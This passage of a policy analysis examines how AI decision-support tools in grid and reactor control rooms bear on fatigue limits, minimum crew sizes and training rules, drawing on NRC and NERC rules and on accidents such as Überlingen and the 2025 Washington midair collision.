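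The same proposal would end plants' annual fatigue reports to the NRC. The NRC argues that the reports show few waivers, that the number has fallen since 2009, and that plants would keep the records for inspectors. Few waivers are some evidence that plants can operate within the limits, but the number of waivers is a poor measure of how tired people are, because Palisades had none in months when some of its workers came close to 72 hours a week. The proposal would also let more plants assess fatigue by video if a trained person is in the room with the worker.

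A separate proposal, published on 1 May, covers microreactors and other designs whose accidents would release little radiation. The law firm Pillsbury describes three options for these plants. They could follow the existing fitness-for-duty rules, use a more flexible set that allows more remote observation, or design their own programme. The last option would be open only to plants that met one of two conditions:

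- The reactor would keep the radiation dose from an accident within 1 rem (10 millisieverts) without any action by an operator.
- No credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could cause a dose above that level.

This extends the reasoning behind the fourth Palisades exemption, since in both cases the rules loosen when a tired person's mistake can do less harm. Few transmission control rooms could pass a similar test. In 2003, operators had to act to stop the blackout from spreading and did not do so in time.

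Both proposals appeared to be pending in late October 2026. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order that had prompted the June proposal.

### Whether lighter work justifies longer shifts

A company that installs a tool like GridOptions might argue that its operators can now work longer shifts because the software does much of the difficult analysis. This argument has some merit, since hours of difficult work are tiring, and an operator who has spent the evening devising switching plans may have little energy left for an emergency at midnight. Longer shifts also mean fewer handovers and more days off.

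Sleep loss impairs some kinds of mental work more than others. In 2010, Julian Lim and David Dinges combined the results of 70 articles on short-term sleep deprivation. The largest effect was on lapses in simple attention tasks, with an effect size of 0.78. The effect on the accuracy of reasoning was only 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. An AI tool that recommends actions takes over much of the reasoning and leaves the operator to watch for occasional problems, which is the kind of work that sleep loss impairs most.

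Workers doing quiet jobs at night sometimes fall asleep. In 1989, Lars Torsvall and colleagues published round-the-clock brain recordings from 25 paper-mill workers, about a fifth of whom slept during the night shift. In March 2011, the only controller in the tower at Reagan National Airport in Washington fell asleep on his fourth consecutive overnight shift, and two airliners landed without help from the tower. Traffic was light, so this would have counted as one of the safer shifts under a rule that allowed longer shifts for lighter work. In the 1995 radar study, the NORAD operators' detection rate fell only between midnight and 7 a.m.

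The three-process model supports the same conclusion because it contains no term for workload. In the example above, the operator's alertness score at 05:00 on the first night is 5.2 regardless of how many recommendations the software has made. Software could improve the score only by letting the operator sleep more or work fewer nights.

None of these studies tested operators using AI tools overnight, and a tool that kept them busy with useful questions might help them stay awake. Until somebody shows this in a control room, lighter work is a poor reason for lengthening night shifts. A company could make a better case for longer day shifts, which avoid the body clock's low point, as long as operators had enough time to sleep between shifts.

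### Fixed limits or company-run systems

A fatigue risk management system replaces some or all fixed limits on working hours with a company-run process. The company uses a model to estimate the fatigue risk of its rosters, collects data on how much its staff sleep, encourages them to report fatigue, investigates whether fatigue contributed to errors, and changes the rosters accordingly. US airlines can use such a system to exceed the normal limits on pilots' hours if the FAA agrees that it is at least as safe.

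The best argument for these systems is that fixed limits miss much of what makes people tired. In the worked example, the operator's first night shift lasts 12 hours and follows a full day off, which is well within the US reactor limits, but by the end the operator has been awake for 24 hours. A company with its own system could notice this and require a nap or a later start. It could also make its rosters stricter after installing a tool that made nights quieter, without waiting for a regulator to change the rules.

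A flexible system can include planned naps, for example. In a 2009 study by Leigh Signal and colleagues, air traffic controllers were given 40 minutes to nap during night shifts. They slept for only about 18 minutes on average, and often badly, but were more alert afterwards than on nights without a nap. A limit on hours gives employers no reason to offer naps, though the NRC's rule comes close to giving them one, because it lets plants exclude a break from a worker's hours if the worker has a proper chance to sleep during it.

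The case for fixed limits is that companies have reasons to underestimate fatigue, since overtime is often cheaper than hiring and many workers want the money. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the unit's operators were probably fatigued, having worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. No federal limit applied to their hours, whereas the NRC's normal limits would have required them to stop within a week.

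A company can also adjust a model until its roster passes. Lowering the acceptable alertness score from 7 to 6 would cut the time spent below it in the four-night rotation from 16.1 hours to 4.2, with none in the last three nights, though the operator would be just as tired. An inspector would need to understand the model to object, but would need only a timesheet to check whether somebody worked 17 hours.

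Relying on staff to report fatigue also has limits. Van Dongen's volunteers did not realise how impaired they were, and Peach Bottom's crew did not report colleagues they could see asleep. In discussing Palisades, the NRC's staff said that plants may not apply training and self-reporting consistently during outages, so neither can replace limits on hours.

A fixed limit is therefore the better minimum protection, particularly for grid operators, who have none under NERC's standards. It should restrict night shifts more tightly than day shifts and require enough time off for sleep. Companies could run their own fatigue management systems within the limit and use what they learn to set rosters that are safer than it requires. Even when the workload is low, an employer that wants to exceed the limit should have to show with sleep records and performance tests that its operators are as alert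 as they would be under it.

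## How many operators must be on shift

Limits on working hours protect operators only if the company employs enough people to cover every shift. Staffing can involve three different numbers, and a company can have plenty of one and too few of another: the seats that must be filled at any moment, the people the company employs to fill them, and the people it can call in when something goes wrong.

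### Seats, employees and people on call

A staffing floor usually sets the number of seats. Keeping one seat occupied all year takes 8,760 hours (24 × 365). An operator on a 40-hour week has 2,080 paid hours a year, but spends some of them away from the control room. Suppose leave takes 160 hours, public holidays 80, sickness 60 and training 160. That leaves 1,620 hours on shift, so:

people per seat = 8,760 / 1,620 = 5.4

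A control room with four seats therefore needs about 22 operators. Giving each operator another 40 hours a year of practice with the recommending software switched off would raise the number needed per seat to 5.5, or about half a person more for the whole room. Removing one seat would save more than five salaries, so a company that installs this software has a strong financial reason to ask whether it still needs every seat.

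The 5.4 is an average, and people don't fall ill evenly through the year. If each of the four operators due on a shift has a 3% chance of being ill, 11% of shifts will be missing at least one operator. With two 12-hour shifts a day, that is about 84 shifts a year on which someone has to work overtime or the room is understaffed.

NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) refers reviewers of new plants to an older criterion for large reactors, that of having enough licensed staff for at least five shift rotations. With five people per seat, each has to work 1,752 hours on shift a year, which is 132 hours, or eleven 12-hour shifts, more than in the example above.

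People on call help only if they can respond in time. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators had only 24 minutes to act, so a colleague who lived 40 minutes away would have arrived too late. The NRC has accepted a response time of up to 10 minutes for engineers who advise a reactor crew. An engineer on site has to reach the crew in that time, while one off site has to answer the request for help. The off-site engineer also needs the crew's displays or similar data, and two means of communication that the same event is unlikely to disable. A grid company could apply the same conditions to a backup operator.

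### The reactor staffing table

Before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted, US rules required one licensed person at the controls of a running reactor and a senior operator on site or on call. Senior operators can direct other operators as well as work the controls themselves. After several investigations of the accident, the NRC published a table of minimum crews in July 1983, which is now in section 50.54(m) of its regulations. These are some of its figures for plants with every reactor running:

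| Plant | Senior operators | Operators | Total per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two reactors, one control room | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two reactors, two control rooms | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Three reactors, three control rooms | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The table is a prescriptive rule. Its numbers depend only on how many reactors and control rooms a plant has and how many of the reactors are running, so a company can't use a software supplier's promises to justify a smaller crew. But if the software created extra checking work, the table would not require extra staff to do it.

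According to the NRC's own guidance, the table reflects how large water-cooled reactors work and could require too many or too few operators at a plant of a different design.

### Testing a crew against the worst events

A plant that wants a smaller crew than the table requires can ask the NRC for an exemption. Since 2005, NRC staff have reviewed these requests with the help of a document called NUREG-1791. The company's case has to cover these steps:

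1. Describe how the plant will run, including what people do, what automation does and how many reactors each operator looks after.
2. Choose the conditions the crew must be able to handle, including the most demanding, and review experience at similar plants.
3. Assign each function to people or machines, then break the human share into tasks and work out what each task requires.
4. Group the tasks into jobs and look for conflicts. The NRC's example is a senior operator who should be keeping an overview of the plant but also has to operate it.
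5. Propose a crew and test whether it can do the work.

A grid company could analyse its worst events in the same way. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and the software that recommends actions is down. Finding the cause takes 6 minutes, devising and checking a remedy takes 7, and switching takes 4. Someone also has to spend 5 minutes on calls to neighbouring control rooms and 6 on unrelated alarms. This adds up to 28 minutes of work, which is too much for one operator, but two can finish in time if one spends 17 minutes on the overload while the other spends 11 on the calls and alarms.

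Now suppose the operators are out of practice and need 10 minutes to find the cause. Dealing with the overload then takes 21 minutes. A third operator would not help unless the crew could split the work of diagnosis, because they have to find the cause before they can devise a remedy. Some problems that look like a shortage of staff are therefore caused by a lack of training.

NuScale, a US developer of small reactors, used this approach to depart from the table. It planned to run up to 12 reactors from one control room, but the table has no figure for more than two reactors sharing a control room. The table would require 30 licensed people per shift for six separate two-reactor plants with one control room each. NuScale first proposed six licensed people per shift for its 12 reactors, and later three.

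The later plan also removed the shift technical advisor, an engineer whom plants had added after Three Mile Island to help crews diagnose abnormal events. According to NRC guidance, the agency's staff accepted this based partly on a task analysis and the results of a control room staffing test. They also considered the displays, the operators' training and a second senior operator who could help the supervisor. Their other reasons were that the plant relied less on operator actions than older designs did and that the crew would have ample time to get outside help.

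NuScale's result therefore depends a lot on the reactors themselves. A grid company could copy the displays and the training, but its operators would still have only minutes to respond to an overloaded line.

The result of a simulator trial also depends on which events the company chooses. If the alarms and phones work in every trial, a crew that couldn't cope without them can still pass.

### The British method for chemical plants

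In 2001, the UK's Health and Safety Executive published a method, developed by the consultancy Entec, for assessing staffing at chemical plants. A company uses it to look for reasons why its present or proposed team would be unable to control a major accident hazard. The method doesn't calculate a minimum number of operators.

Half of the method is a set of yes-or-no questions about specific accident scenarios. Assessors ask whether the team could detect the problem, diagnose it and return the plant to a safe state in time. They check, for example, whether someone is always watching the process, whether phone calls and nuisance alarms could distract that person, and whether anyone needed to help could arrive soon enough. If any answer is unsatisfactory, the staffing arrangement fails for that scenario, even if the team copes well on most days.

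The other half uses "ladders", which rank descriptions of practice from poor to very good. Assessors place the team on a ladder for each subject, such as situation awareness, fatigue, training and the management of change. Each ladder has a line below which the arrangement is unacceptable. In 2004, the Energy Institute, a professional body, published a user guide that extended the method to automated plant.

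This method is cheaper than building a simulator, and the ladders can show when a team is large enough but too tired or badly trained. But the answers depend on the assessors' judgement, and a company planning to cut jobs may prefer answers that support the cuts. The method works better if night-shift operators take part in the assessment. For a grid control room, the question about distractions may be the most useful, because an event that overloads lines also brings in phone calls.

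### Part 53

The NRC has now made analysis the normal way to set crew sizes for some new reactors. Its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) added Part 53 to the agency's regulations, effective 29 April 2026. Companies can still use the two older licensing routes instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

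Under Part 53, the company proposes its own staffing and the NRC decides whether to approve it. The requirements depend on which of two classes the plant is in. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant can keep the effects of an accident within limits without human action, and every other plant is "interaction-dependent".

The staffing plan for an interaction-dependent plant must show that the proposed number, positions and qualifications of operators are enough to maintain safety in every mode of operation. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires the company to support the plan with human factors analyses, which study how people will do the work. NRC reviewers check the plan using an updated version of the NUREG-1791 steps.

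To count as self-reliant, a plant has to meet five criteria, set out in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

- It meets the NRC's safety limits without relying on anyone to act during an accident.
- Its risk assessment shows the same for the other events that the company has to analyse.
- No function required for safety depends on human action.
- No credible human mistake can disable the safety features, and no equipment failure would require someone to operate them by hand.
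- The plant doesn't need any important human action as an extra layer of defence.

Self-reliant plants use "generally licensed" reactor operators. These operators qualify through the plant's own NRC-approved training and examination programme instead of applying to the NRC for individual licences. The plant sends the NRC their names once a year. CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, a copy of another section of Part 53, requires them to be able to interpret plant data, assess an emergency, shut down the reactor, send out maintenance staff and notify the authorities.

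Even a self-reliant plant needs enough of these operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually and to keep someone in charge at all times. They must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. Plants in both classes must also explain how an engineer or physical scientist who knows the plant will be available to help with situations that the procedures and training don't cover. One engineer can serve several similar plants if the company has analysed the workload.

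eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* requires a plant to keep the crew set out in its approved plan until it has permanently shut down and removed its fuel. While workers load fuel, a qualified person with no other duties must supervise them directly, except in designs that refuel while running. Software may replace a person in adjusting the plant's output to follow grid demand, as long as an operator or an automatic system can immediately refuse an unsafe request.

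Under Part 53, a plant could automate nearly everything and still be interaction-dependent if someone had to open one valve during an accident. The classification doesn't depend on how much of the work is automated. A transmission control room would also be interaction-dependent, because people still have to act when lines fail.

### What the grid standards require

No NERC standard sets the number of operators in a grid control room. The main standard on the subject, PER-003-2, *Operating Personnel Credentials*, requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to fill their real-time operating positions with certified operators. Someone without a certificate may do the work only if a certified operator at the same position supervises them directly.

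A company shows that it complies by giving auditors a list of its positions, the certificates of the people who fill them, and work schedules or logs. The company writes the list itself, so if it removed a position after installing new software, it would have one fewer to fill and would still comply with PER-003-2, provided it could carry out its duties under other standards.

An older NERC standard, PER-004-2 (*Reliability Coordination*), came closer to setting a minimum staffing level. It required each reliability coordinator to have trained and certified operators "24 hours per day, seven days per week". It didn't specify how many, and it didn't apply to transmission operators or balancing authorities.

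That standard is no longer in force. A review team recommended retiring it, arguing that other standards already covered the same matters. The team reasoned in NERC's *Periodic Review Template* (2016) that reliability coordinators must monitor the grid and ensure that someone or something assesses its condition at least every 30 minutes, which they could not do without operating around the clock. NERC (2018) held the final ballot in April. In November, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, approved the retirement along with PER-003-2 (Balch & Bingham, *FERC Approves Reliability Standard PER-003-2*, 2018).

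The team's reasoning is weaker now that software can do more of the monitoring. A program can assess the grid every 30 minutes in an empty room, so the 30-minute requirement doesn't by itself guarantee that a person is present. Automatic assessments also don't always run when they should. In 2003, MISO's was effectively out of service for almost four hours. A short rule requiring people to be present would have duplicated the other standards in 2018, but it would be useful today.

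### One controller at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes. Two controllers had been on duty at the Zurich control centre responsible for the airspace, but according to the Aviation Safety Network, one went to rest about 20 minutes before the collision because traffic had decreased. This was normal practice at night.

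FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that the remaining controller had to guide an unexpected Airbus arriving at a nearby airport, using a second radar screen about ten feet from the one that showed the two aircraft. Maintenance had disabled both his visual collision warning and the main phone system, and the backup phone system was incorrectly programmed. A controller in Karlsruhe saw a collision warning on his display and tried to call Zurich three times, but couldn't get through.

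The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance devices directed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended.

The German investigators named the late instruction and the Russian crew's decision to follow it as the immediate causes. They also blamed the company that ran the control centre for failing to keep every open workstation staffed and for letting one controller work alone on quiet nights. A second controller could have handled the Airbus, so the first would have had no reason to leave his screen.

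One controller may have been enough for a quiet night with working equipment, but the company didn't require more when it took the equipment out of service for planned maintenance. A grid control room could avoid this mistake by setting two minimums, such as two operators when the recommending software, alarms and phones all work and three when any of them is down. It could then schedule maintenance for shifts that already have three.

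### Combined positions in Washington

A control room can have enough people and still give one of them too much to do. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) presented the investigators' analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), reporting that five qualified people were working in the tower that night. The airport employed fewer controllers than its target, but the number in the tower was adequate under FAA rules.

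Even so, one controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters. The tower had a separate position for each and could combine them when traffic was light. The supervisor had enough staff to separate them but chose not to.

In the 20 minutes before the collision, the controller was responsible for between 7 and 12 aircraft. He later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" about 10 to 15 minutes before it, when he had about ten aircraft. He considered asking for a second controller but decided against it when a helicopter left the area. Traffic then increased again. There were 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes, and about 90 seconds before the collision he had 12 aircraft. If the positions had been separated, one controller would have had the seven aeroplanes and another the five helicopters.

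The NTSB found that the positions should have been separate, and that the helicopter crew might then have received an earlier and more useful warning. It also blamed the collision on the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and on the failure to act on earlier recommendations about the risk of a collision near the airport.

The tower's staffing rule weakened over the years, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026). Under the 2016 rule, the helicopter position "must be open". By 2023 the tower "must normally" separate it from the other position, and by 2024 it "should normally" do so. On the day of the accident the positions were separate for less than an hour and a half. Controllers no longer had to record why they had combined the positions, so managers could not easily see whether doing so had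 become routine.

Some controllers told investigators that combining positions improved their awareness and reduced their workload, because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. Others valued having a second person watch the traffic. Both groups could be right at different times, since coordination takes up a larger share of the work when traffic is light.

The tower left the choice to people who were in a poor position to make it. The controller was busy, and the supervisor had been working for more than four hours, including over two as supervisor. Unlike controllers, supervisors did not have to take regular breaks, and the NTSB concluded that the supervisor was probably less alert as a result. He said afterwards that there had been only one helicopter at a time, although there had been five during the earlier peak.

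A collision alert sounded, but Wilson (2026), in another NTSB presentation on the accident, notes that such alerts were common at the airport and that controllers may have become used to them. The NTSB recommended limiting how long supervisors work without a break and giving them a tool to help judge risk.

Grid control rooms also combine desks on quiet nights. A company could set a threshold at which it must separate them again, such as a certain number of simultaneous overloads or one failed software tool, and log every time it combines them. Software could count the overloads and alert the supervisor. This would help because an operator with too much to do is unlikely to stop and assess their own workload.

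### One pilot during cruise

Aviation regulators have studied crew size more thoroughly than grid regulators have. Large airliners need two pilots, although much of a long cruise is automated. Aircraft manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

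EASA's study, published in 2025, concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main difficulties: the pilot could become incapacitated, tired or drowsy, and would have nobody to cross-check their actions. That article's headline overstates the finding, because EASA left open whether new technology could change the answer. The study found too little evidence to rule out more accidents with single-pilot cruise, but it didn't show that there would be more.

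Cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight, so none of those difficulties comes from having too much work. The second pilot is there partly to notice mistakes and partly to take over if the first falls ill or asleep. A pilot asleep elsewhere in the aircraft can't notice mistakes, and can take over only after waking up, reaching the cockpit and finding out what has happened.

EASA also put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a person, whereas North American grid companies can reduce the number of positions without first showing NERC that the smaller crew is as safe.

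### Whether AI justifies smaller crews

The usual argument for smaller crews requires several assumptions to get from "AI cuts the workload" to "a control room needs fewer people."

The chemical plant experiment supports the claim that AI reduces workload. On a grid, however, operators may spend some of the time that software saves on the extra balancing that the Nordic operators expected, so their total workload would fall by less.

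A lower average workload also doesn't mean a lower peak. Suppose a control room has the following day, with work measured by how many operators it would keep fully occupied:

| Period | Length | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20 hours | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Busy | 3.5 hours | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Emergency | 0.5 hours | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Average over the day | | 1.15 | 0.63 |

The tool cuts the average workload by 45%, but it does not reduce the workload during the emergency, because it plans from forecasts and the forecasts did not include the event. The room therefore needs three operators with or without the tool. If they have lost practice and work 20% more slowly in the emergency, the peak workload rises to 3.1 operators and the room needs a fourth.

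A different tool might help during emergencies, but only if it is working when they happen. Suppose a control room has ten hours of emergencies a year and its software is down 1% of the time. If outages and emergencies are unrelated, operators will be without the software for about six minutes of those ten hours. But an emergency can itself disable the software, for instance by cutting off measurements from substations. If all emergencies were equally long and the software was down throughout a fifth of them, operators would be without it for two hours. A company should therefore check how often the software fails during emergencies, because its overall availability could be very misleading.

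Besides sharing the workload, several operators on shift can cover for each other during breaks or illness and catch each other's mistakes. Software could do some of that checking, but it is poor at checking its own recommendations.

Some companies might accept a smaller crew because they can call in more people. That could work for a storm forecast a day ahead. It would not have worked at Überlingen, where the controller had less than a minute after he noticed the problem, and it would have been difficult in Ohio in 2003.

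Staffing every shift for the worst half-hour of the year leaves most operators with little to do the rest of the time. Boredom can make people worse at monitoring, and the extra salaries are expensive. Instead of all watching the same screens, spare operators could study the next day's planned outages or practise in a nearby simulator, as long as they could return within a few minutes and the company tested this regularly.

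A company can make a good case for fewer staff when the work it has automated never had to be done on shift. For example, if GridOptions saves its planning office two days a week, the company can cut its daytime planners' hours while keeping the same minimum crew in the control room. To reduce that crew, it should have to show that a smaller one can handle the worst credible events with the software switched off.

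## Training and practice requirements

A crew can handle an emergency with the software switched off only if its members have learned to work without it and haven't lost the skill. A rule can require four different things to secure this:

- Hours of instruction. These are easy to check, but an operator can attend every hour and learn little.
- A passed test. This shows that the operator had the skill on the day, though someone who passes in March may have lost it by December.
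- Recent practice. The operator's licence stays active only if they have done the job a set number of times within a set period. This protects a skill only if the job still uses it.
- Proven performance with tools unavailable. This is the performance-based kind of rule described earlier, and it measures what operators can do in an outage.

### How the North American grid gained and lost its 32 hours

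In March 2007, FERC approved NERC's first mandatory training standard, PER-002-0. The standard required transmission operators and balancing authorities to give their control room staff at least five days of emergency training a year, using "realistic simulations". Another standard set the same minimum for reliability coordinators.

FERC approved a replacement, PER-005-1, in November 2010. From April 2011, every operator had to receive at least 32 hours of emergency training every 12 months. The new minimum was probably slightly lower than five days' training, which would be 40 hours at eight hours a day. FERC said the standard helped close a gap found after the 2003 blackout, when investigators concluded that operators lacked the training to keep the grid reliable in an emergency (Federal Register, 2010).

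PER-005-1 also required a "systematic approach to training". A company using this approach works out which skills each job needs, trains people in them, checks that they can do the job and adjusts the course if it isn't working. NERC later cited this requirement as a reason for dropping the 32 hours.

In March 2014, NERC asked FERC to approve PER-005-2, which extended training to more kinds of staff but set no minimum number of hours. FERC approved it that June, and it replaced the old standard in July 2016, so the 32-hour minimum lasted a little over five years. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) repeats NERC's reason for the change, but FERC's own findings don't discuss whether operators would get less emergency training without the minimum.

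### Does NERC's reason justify having no minimum?

NERC argued that a uniform minimum for emergency training ignores differences between companies. In the *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2014), the drafting team concluded that each company should decide how much of this training its operators need, based on its characteristics and the risk it poses to the grid. For example, a utility with a few lines at the edge of the network has fewer kinds of emergency to prepare for than one whose lines carry power across several states.

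But a minimum doesn't stop companies from providing more training. If one company's analysis shows that its operators need 20 hours a year and another's shows that they need 50, a 32-hour minimum makes the first company provide 12 extra hours and doesn't affect the second. NERC's argument therefore applies only to companies whose operators need less than the minimum, and NERC gave no example of one in its explanation.

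If the requirement proved unnecessary, it would also waste little time. In the four-seat control room described earlier, 22 operators each spend 1,620 hours a year on shift. Twelve unnecessary hours each would total 264 hours, or about a sixth of one operator's annual shift time.

NERC also considered the 32 hours redundant. FERC had ruled in 2010 that any systematic approach includes continual training to refresh operators' knowledge, so companies would still have to provide it. However, each company now decides how much. If a company chooses eight hours a year, an auditor can check that it delivered them but has no required minimum to compare them with. The new standard's table of violations covers companies that deliver no training based on their task lists, but has no entry for those that deliver too little.

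NERC's better argument was that the 32-hour requirement was not based on results. NERC's *Project 2010-01 Training* calls it "unnecessarily prescriptive". An operator could have spent all 32 hours listening to lectures. But NERC did not replace the hours with a result that operators had to achieve.

FERC raised the possibility of performance measures in 2010. Most companies that commented on them said the measures were not feasible or not needed. One utility, NorthWestern, suggested several methods, including testing operators on a standard set of simulated challenges. FERC accepted that measures for this standard might be impracticable. PER-005-2 therefore sets out a process for companies to follow and lets them set the amount of training and most of the pass marks.

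NERC's *PER-005 Standards White Paper* (2013) describes a review of 208 grid events since October 2010 whose causes had been coded. Human error or inadequate training contributed to ten of them. Six of the ten involved the loss of control room software or the telemetry that feeds it, and reviewers attributed two of those six to training.

NERC used these figures to decide that engineers who maintain the software did not need mandatory training. The figures are not evidence that operators would manage without a minimum number of training hours, because a minimum was in force throughout the period.

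PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, proposed instead that an industry body accredit whole training programmes, so that companies could spend less effort documenting each person's training. FERC replied that companies could use accreditation if their programmes also met PER-005-2, but that a fundamentally different approach would need a new or revised standard.

### What PER-005-2 still requires

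Under NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, the text of PER-005-2, a company has to:

1. List the real-time tasks its operators perform that affect the grid's reliability, and review the list every calendar year.
2. Design training around those tasks, deliver it and evaluate the programme every calendar year.
3. Verify "at least once" that each operator can perform each task assigned to them.
4. Verify operators' ability to perform any new or modified task within six months of the change.
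5. Provide emergency training with simulation technology, if the company controls equipment subject to certain critical limits or has protection systems or operating guides for dealing with breaches of them. Exceeding one of these limits could cause a cascading blackout.

NERC rates only the third requirement as high-risk, yet an operator who showed in 2016 that they could relieve an overload might never have to show it again unless the task changed.

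Installing a tool like GridOptions would probably change the task of relieving an overload, which would trigger the six-month check. The company would then have to verify that operators can do the task with the tool, but not that they can still do it without the tool. Operators could also use the tool for almost six months before anyone verified that they could use it properly. The company's own method determines what goes on the task list, so the company has a lot of influence over whether the check happens at all.

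A company could fix much of this without a new rule. NERC's guidance gives an example of a well-written task, bringing an overloaded part of the system back within normal limits. The company could add a second version of the task in which the software that recommends actions is unavailable. It would then have to train operators for that version and verify within six months that they could do it. To find out whether they kept the skill, it would have to retest them voluntarily.

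The simulator doesn't have to copy the company's own grid. In 2010, almost everyone who commented on the issue opposed requiring this. They argued that operators mainly need to understand behaviour common to all grids, such as how generators respond to a change in frequency. Portland General Electric estimated that a simulator of its own system could cost several hundred thousand dollars up front and need engineers to maintain it. The Bonneville Power Administration, which already had one, was the only commenter in favour. It suggested a shared simulator of the whole interconnected grid that companies could use remotely.

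A generic simulator could give operators useful practice at working without AI recommendations, because it would be unlikely to include their company's own tool. But they could not practise on it for that tool failing halfway through an event, or learn to predict where power will flow on their own lines.

### Certification in North America and Europe

North American operators must also keep a NERC certificate, which they first earn by passing an exam and then renew every three years. To renew, they have long needed 140 to 200 hours of approved continuing education, depending on the type of certificate, with reliability coordinators needing the most. At least 30 of those hours must involve simulation.

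This is still a minimum number of hours, and its total of about 47 to 67 hours a year is higher than the minimum NERC dropped. But the hours can cover many subjects besides emergencies, and only 10 hours a year, on average, must be simulation. None of that simulation has to be done with decision support switched off.

The European Union's 2017 guideline on electricity transmission system operation requires transmission companies to formally assess and certify their real-time operators before letting them work unsupervised. The assessment can be oral, written or practical. Certificates last up to five years, but the company can extend them and may consider continuing training and practical experience when it does.

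The guideline also requires training in a simulated control room. It sets no minimum number of hours or shifts, and leaves each company to decide how often its operators train.

European operators may therefore have to repeat their assessment, which North American operators don't under PER-005-2. But a European operator's employer sets the standard and awards the certificate. A company using GridOptions could let operators use the tool throughout the assessment and learn nothing about how they perform without it.

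### Recent-practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

US reactor operators must work regularly in the control room to keep their licences active. As Gan and Gan summarise the rules, an operator must perform the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events annually, on a simulator where necessary.

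The quarterly minimum of seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts comes to 56 or 60 hours. An operator who works 1,620 hours a year on shift does about 405 a quarter, roughly seven times the minimum. The rule therefore mainly affects people who hold a licence but spend most of their time on other work, such as managers and instructors.

A minimum number of shifts would do little to prevent skill loss caused by automation. A grid operator could work 30 shifts a quarter, approve recommended plans on all of them and never devise a remedy. The operator would easily meet the minimum while losing the skill needed in an outage. The annual test for reactor operators is a more useful model, because it can show that someone who has worked plenty of shifts still can't handle an abnormal event.

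The airline rule is more specific about what counts as practice. A pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Without this rule, a long-haul pilot could spend hundreds of hours in the air and rarely land. A grid rule could similarly require operators to devise a minimum number of remedies without the tool, instead of requiring a minimum number of hours at a desk.

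But take-offs and landings are a small part of flying. In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in training and normal operations, because constant use of automation doesn't reinforce manual skills. A working group of government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year.

The 2016 audit also found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation stayed proficient at flying manually. The FAA had asked for more manual flying practice three years earlier but could not tell whether pilots were getting it.

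Since March 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to fly without reliable airspeed readings. This requirement ensures that pilots get some practice for when automation or instruments are unavailable, but it doesn't measure how much they fly by hand on ordinary flights.

### How a better checker can weaken the human reserve

Companies have a financial reason to let unaided practice decline, even if they take outages seriously. Gan and Gan explain why with a mathematical model of an organisation in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. In a control room, the checker could be software that looks for dangerous switching plans.

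Practice takes time away from routine work, so the organisation chooses how much to pay for. In the main illustration it bears the full cost of any error it misses. With false alarms fixed at 5%, the share of errors detected is:

detection = Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) - 1.645)

Φ reverses the function z used earlier, turning a distance on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. K is the skill people have gained from training and practice, G is the information the checker adds, and 0.25 is what people could detect without specific training. When the checker fails, G falls to zero.

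The illustration compares three checkers, with G at 2.25, 6.25 and 16. After the checker has worked for a long time, the organisation ends up in one of these positions:

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Skill, K | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
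| Five periods after it fails | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Ten periods after it fails | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation with chosen inputs, not from measurements of any real organisation, so the 21.5% is not an estimate of how many bad plans grid operators would catch.

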